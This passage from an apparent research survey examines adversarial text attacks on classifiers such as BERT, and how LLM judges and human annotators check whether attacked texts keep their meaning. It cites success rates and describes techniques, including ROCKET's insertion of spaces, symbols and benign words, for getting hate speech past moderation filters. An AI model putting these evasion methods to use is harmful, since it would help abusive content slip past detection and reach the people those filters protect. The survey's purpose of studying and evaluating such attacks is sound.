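Agreement between two judges is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases in which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a kappa of 0.68 with one human annotator and 0.64 with another on 150 examples, and the two annotators had a kappa of 0.63 with each other. The model therefore agreed with each annotator about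 as well as they agreed with each other, but the annotators' kappa also shows that people often disagree about equivalence.

A checker can often agree with human annotators even if its errors all go in one direction. The checker in *SECA* (2025) accepted every text that the human annotators considered equivalent, but one annotator rejected 23% of the texts it accepted and the other rejected 32%. The reported figures would fit a sample of 52 texts, of which the checker accepted 31 and the annotators 24 and 21. A lenient checker is risky inside an attack because the search keeps proposing texts until the checker accepts one.

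*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) applied several filters to 936,742 attacks on toxicity detectors, removing duplicates and texts that had poor grammar, read unnaturally or no longer seemed toxic. This left 28% of the attacks. Human reviewers checked 200 texts at each stage. The share they considered toxic rose from 88.5% to 94.2%, and the share they considered natural rose from 79.6% to 86.0%, although both gains are uncertain with samples of this size. The language model used as a judge, a small Mistral model from 2023, was only 76% accurate, so the team also required a second classifier to agree.

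Current models are much stronger, but each judge still needs checking on the kind of text it will assess. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators on a given task.

### Do insertion and deletion keep their advantage?

People labelled the output of several attacks described earlier, and most of their labels matched those of the original texts. The samples ranged from 40 texts for the 2019 Metropolis-Hastings attack to 300 for CLARE. For TextFooler, which only swaps words, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reports that the labels for the original and edited versions agreed on 92% of 100 film-review texts and 85% of 100 SNLI texts.

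*AdvExpander* (2020) describes an attack that adds words to a text instead of replacing them, which can preserve the text's label better. For each dataset, three workers labelled each of 200 texts, alongside versions made by TextFooler, which replaces words. They were about as accurate on the expanded texts as on the unedited ones. When they judged whether two questions were duplicates, their accuracy on TextFooler's texts fell to 71.5%, partly because of swaps such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

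The results for BAE allow a rough estimate of how often an attack fools the classifier without changing the text's true label. On Amazon reviews, replacement alone succeeded on 62.5% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly, and replacement combined with insertion succeeded on 85.4%. If 85% of the first group of successes and 79% of the second kept their labels, which are the annotators' least favourable figures for insertion, the rates fall to 53% and 67%. The advantage of adding insertion then shrinks from 23 points to 14.

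CLARE's lead is less secure. On film-review sentences from SST2, Li and colleagues reported success rates of 97.8% for CLARE and 89.8% for TextFooler. Multiplying these rates by the survey's label figures gives 54% for CLARE and 77% for TextFooler, which reverses the ranking. The calculation is crude because the survey used different reviews and the toolkit's looser version of CLARE.

Stricter automatic similarity limits don't establish whether the edited text keeps its meaning either. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CLARE still beat TextFooler on all five tasks at a minimum similarity of 0.95, but a text can lose a negation and still pass this kind of limit. Ni tested different mixes of edits, and Li and colleagues tested single actions. These experiments measured success, modification rate and perplexity but didn't use human labels for each version, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes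 from valid adversarial examples.

Deletion deserves the most suspicion because removing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Fraud's Bargain Attack favours the words that matter most to the victim model, and in the earlier example, "The film was never dull", it picks "never" 75% of the time. If k is 10 and the scores stay the same, it proposes deleting "never" in 1.5% of iterations, which gives a 78% chance of proposing it at least once in 100 iterations. The deletion changes one word in five, within the 25% limit. Ni and colleagues return the successful text with the fewest modifications, so if the chain accepts the deletion and the label flips, a text that keeps the meaning but needs two substitutions won't replace it.

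The 2019 attack's ban on editing negations would prevent this, but a complete ban would also have to cover words such as "hardly". Substitution should be banned from changing these words too. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the edit counted as a success when BERT's label changed to positive.

### When the message only has to get through

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that much of this concern is misplaced for spam and abuse. Someone posting an insult wants to get past the filter and be understood, and a reader who notices a strange space in the middle of a word still gets the message. Chen and colleagues therefore put success, preserved meaning and few queries ahead of small edits and good grammar.

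The paper's own attack, ROCKET, imitates people who know nothing about language models. It inserts spaces or symbols; deletes, swaps or replaces letters; and adds harmless words such as "peace" at the beginning or end of the text. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the average number of queries in parentheses.

| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 10.4 (78) | 56.8 (139) | 72.4 (19) |
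| Sensitive information | 23.9 (95) | 90.3 (141) | 84.5 (21) |
| Unverified reviews | 9.0 (740) | 43.0 (1,625) | 38.7 (219) |
| Spam | 0.2 (962) | 2.2 (4,336) | 1.1 (60) |

Crude insertions and deletions worked better than careful word swaps on hate speech and needed far fewer queries, but no method worked on spam. Insertion has a clear practical advantage for preserving meaning because it can disguise a message without removing any of it.

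Under this argument, readers may notice the edits, but the meaning must still survive. Chen, Gao and colleagues rank preserving meaning among the top priorities. They also accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Tonni and colleagues add the examples of fake reviews and phishing emails, which fail if the reader becomes suspicious. Even for abuse, where style matters least, a text that evades detection may no longer be abusive. In the *TaeBench* sample, reviewers found that about one in nine of the unfiltered attacks was no longer toxic, as when "incompetent idiots" became "capable geeks".
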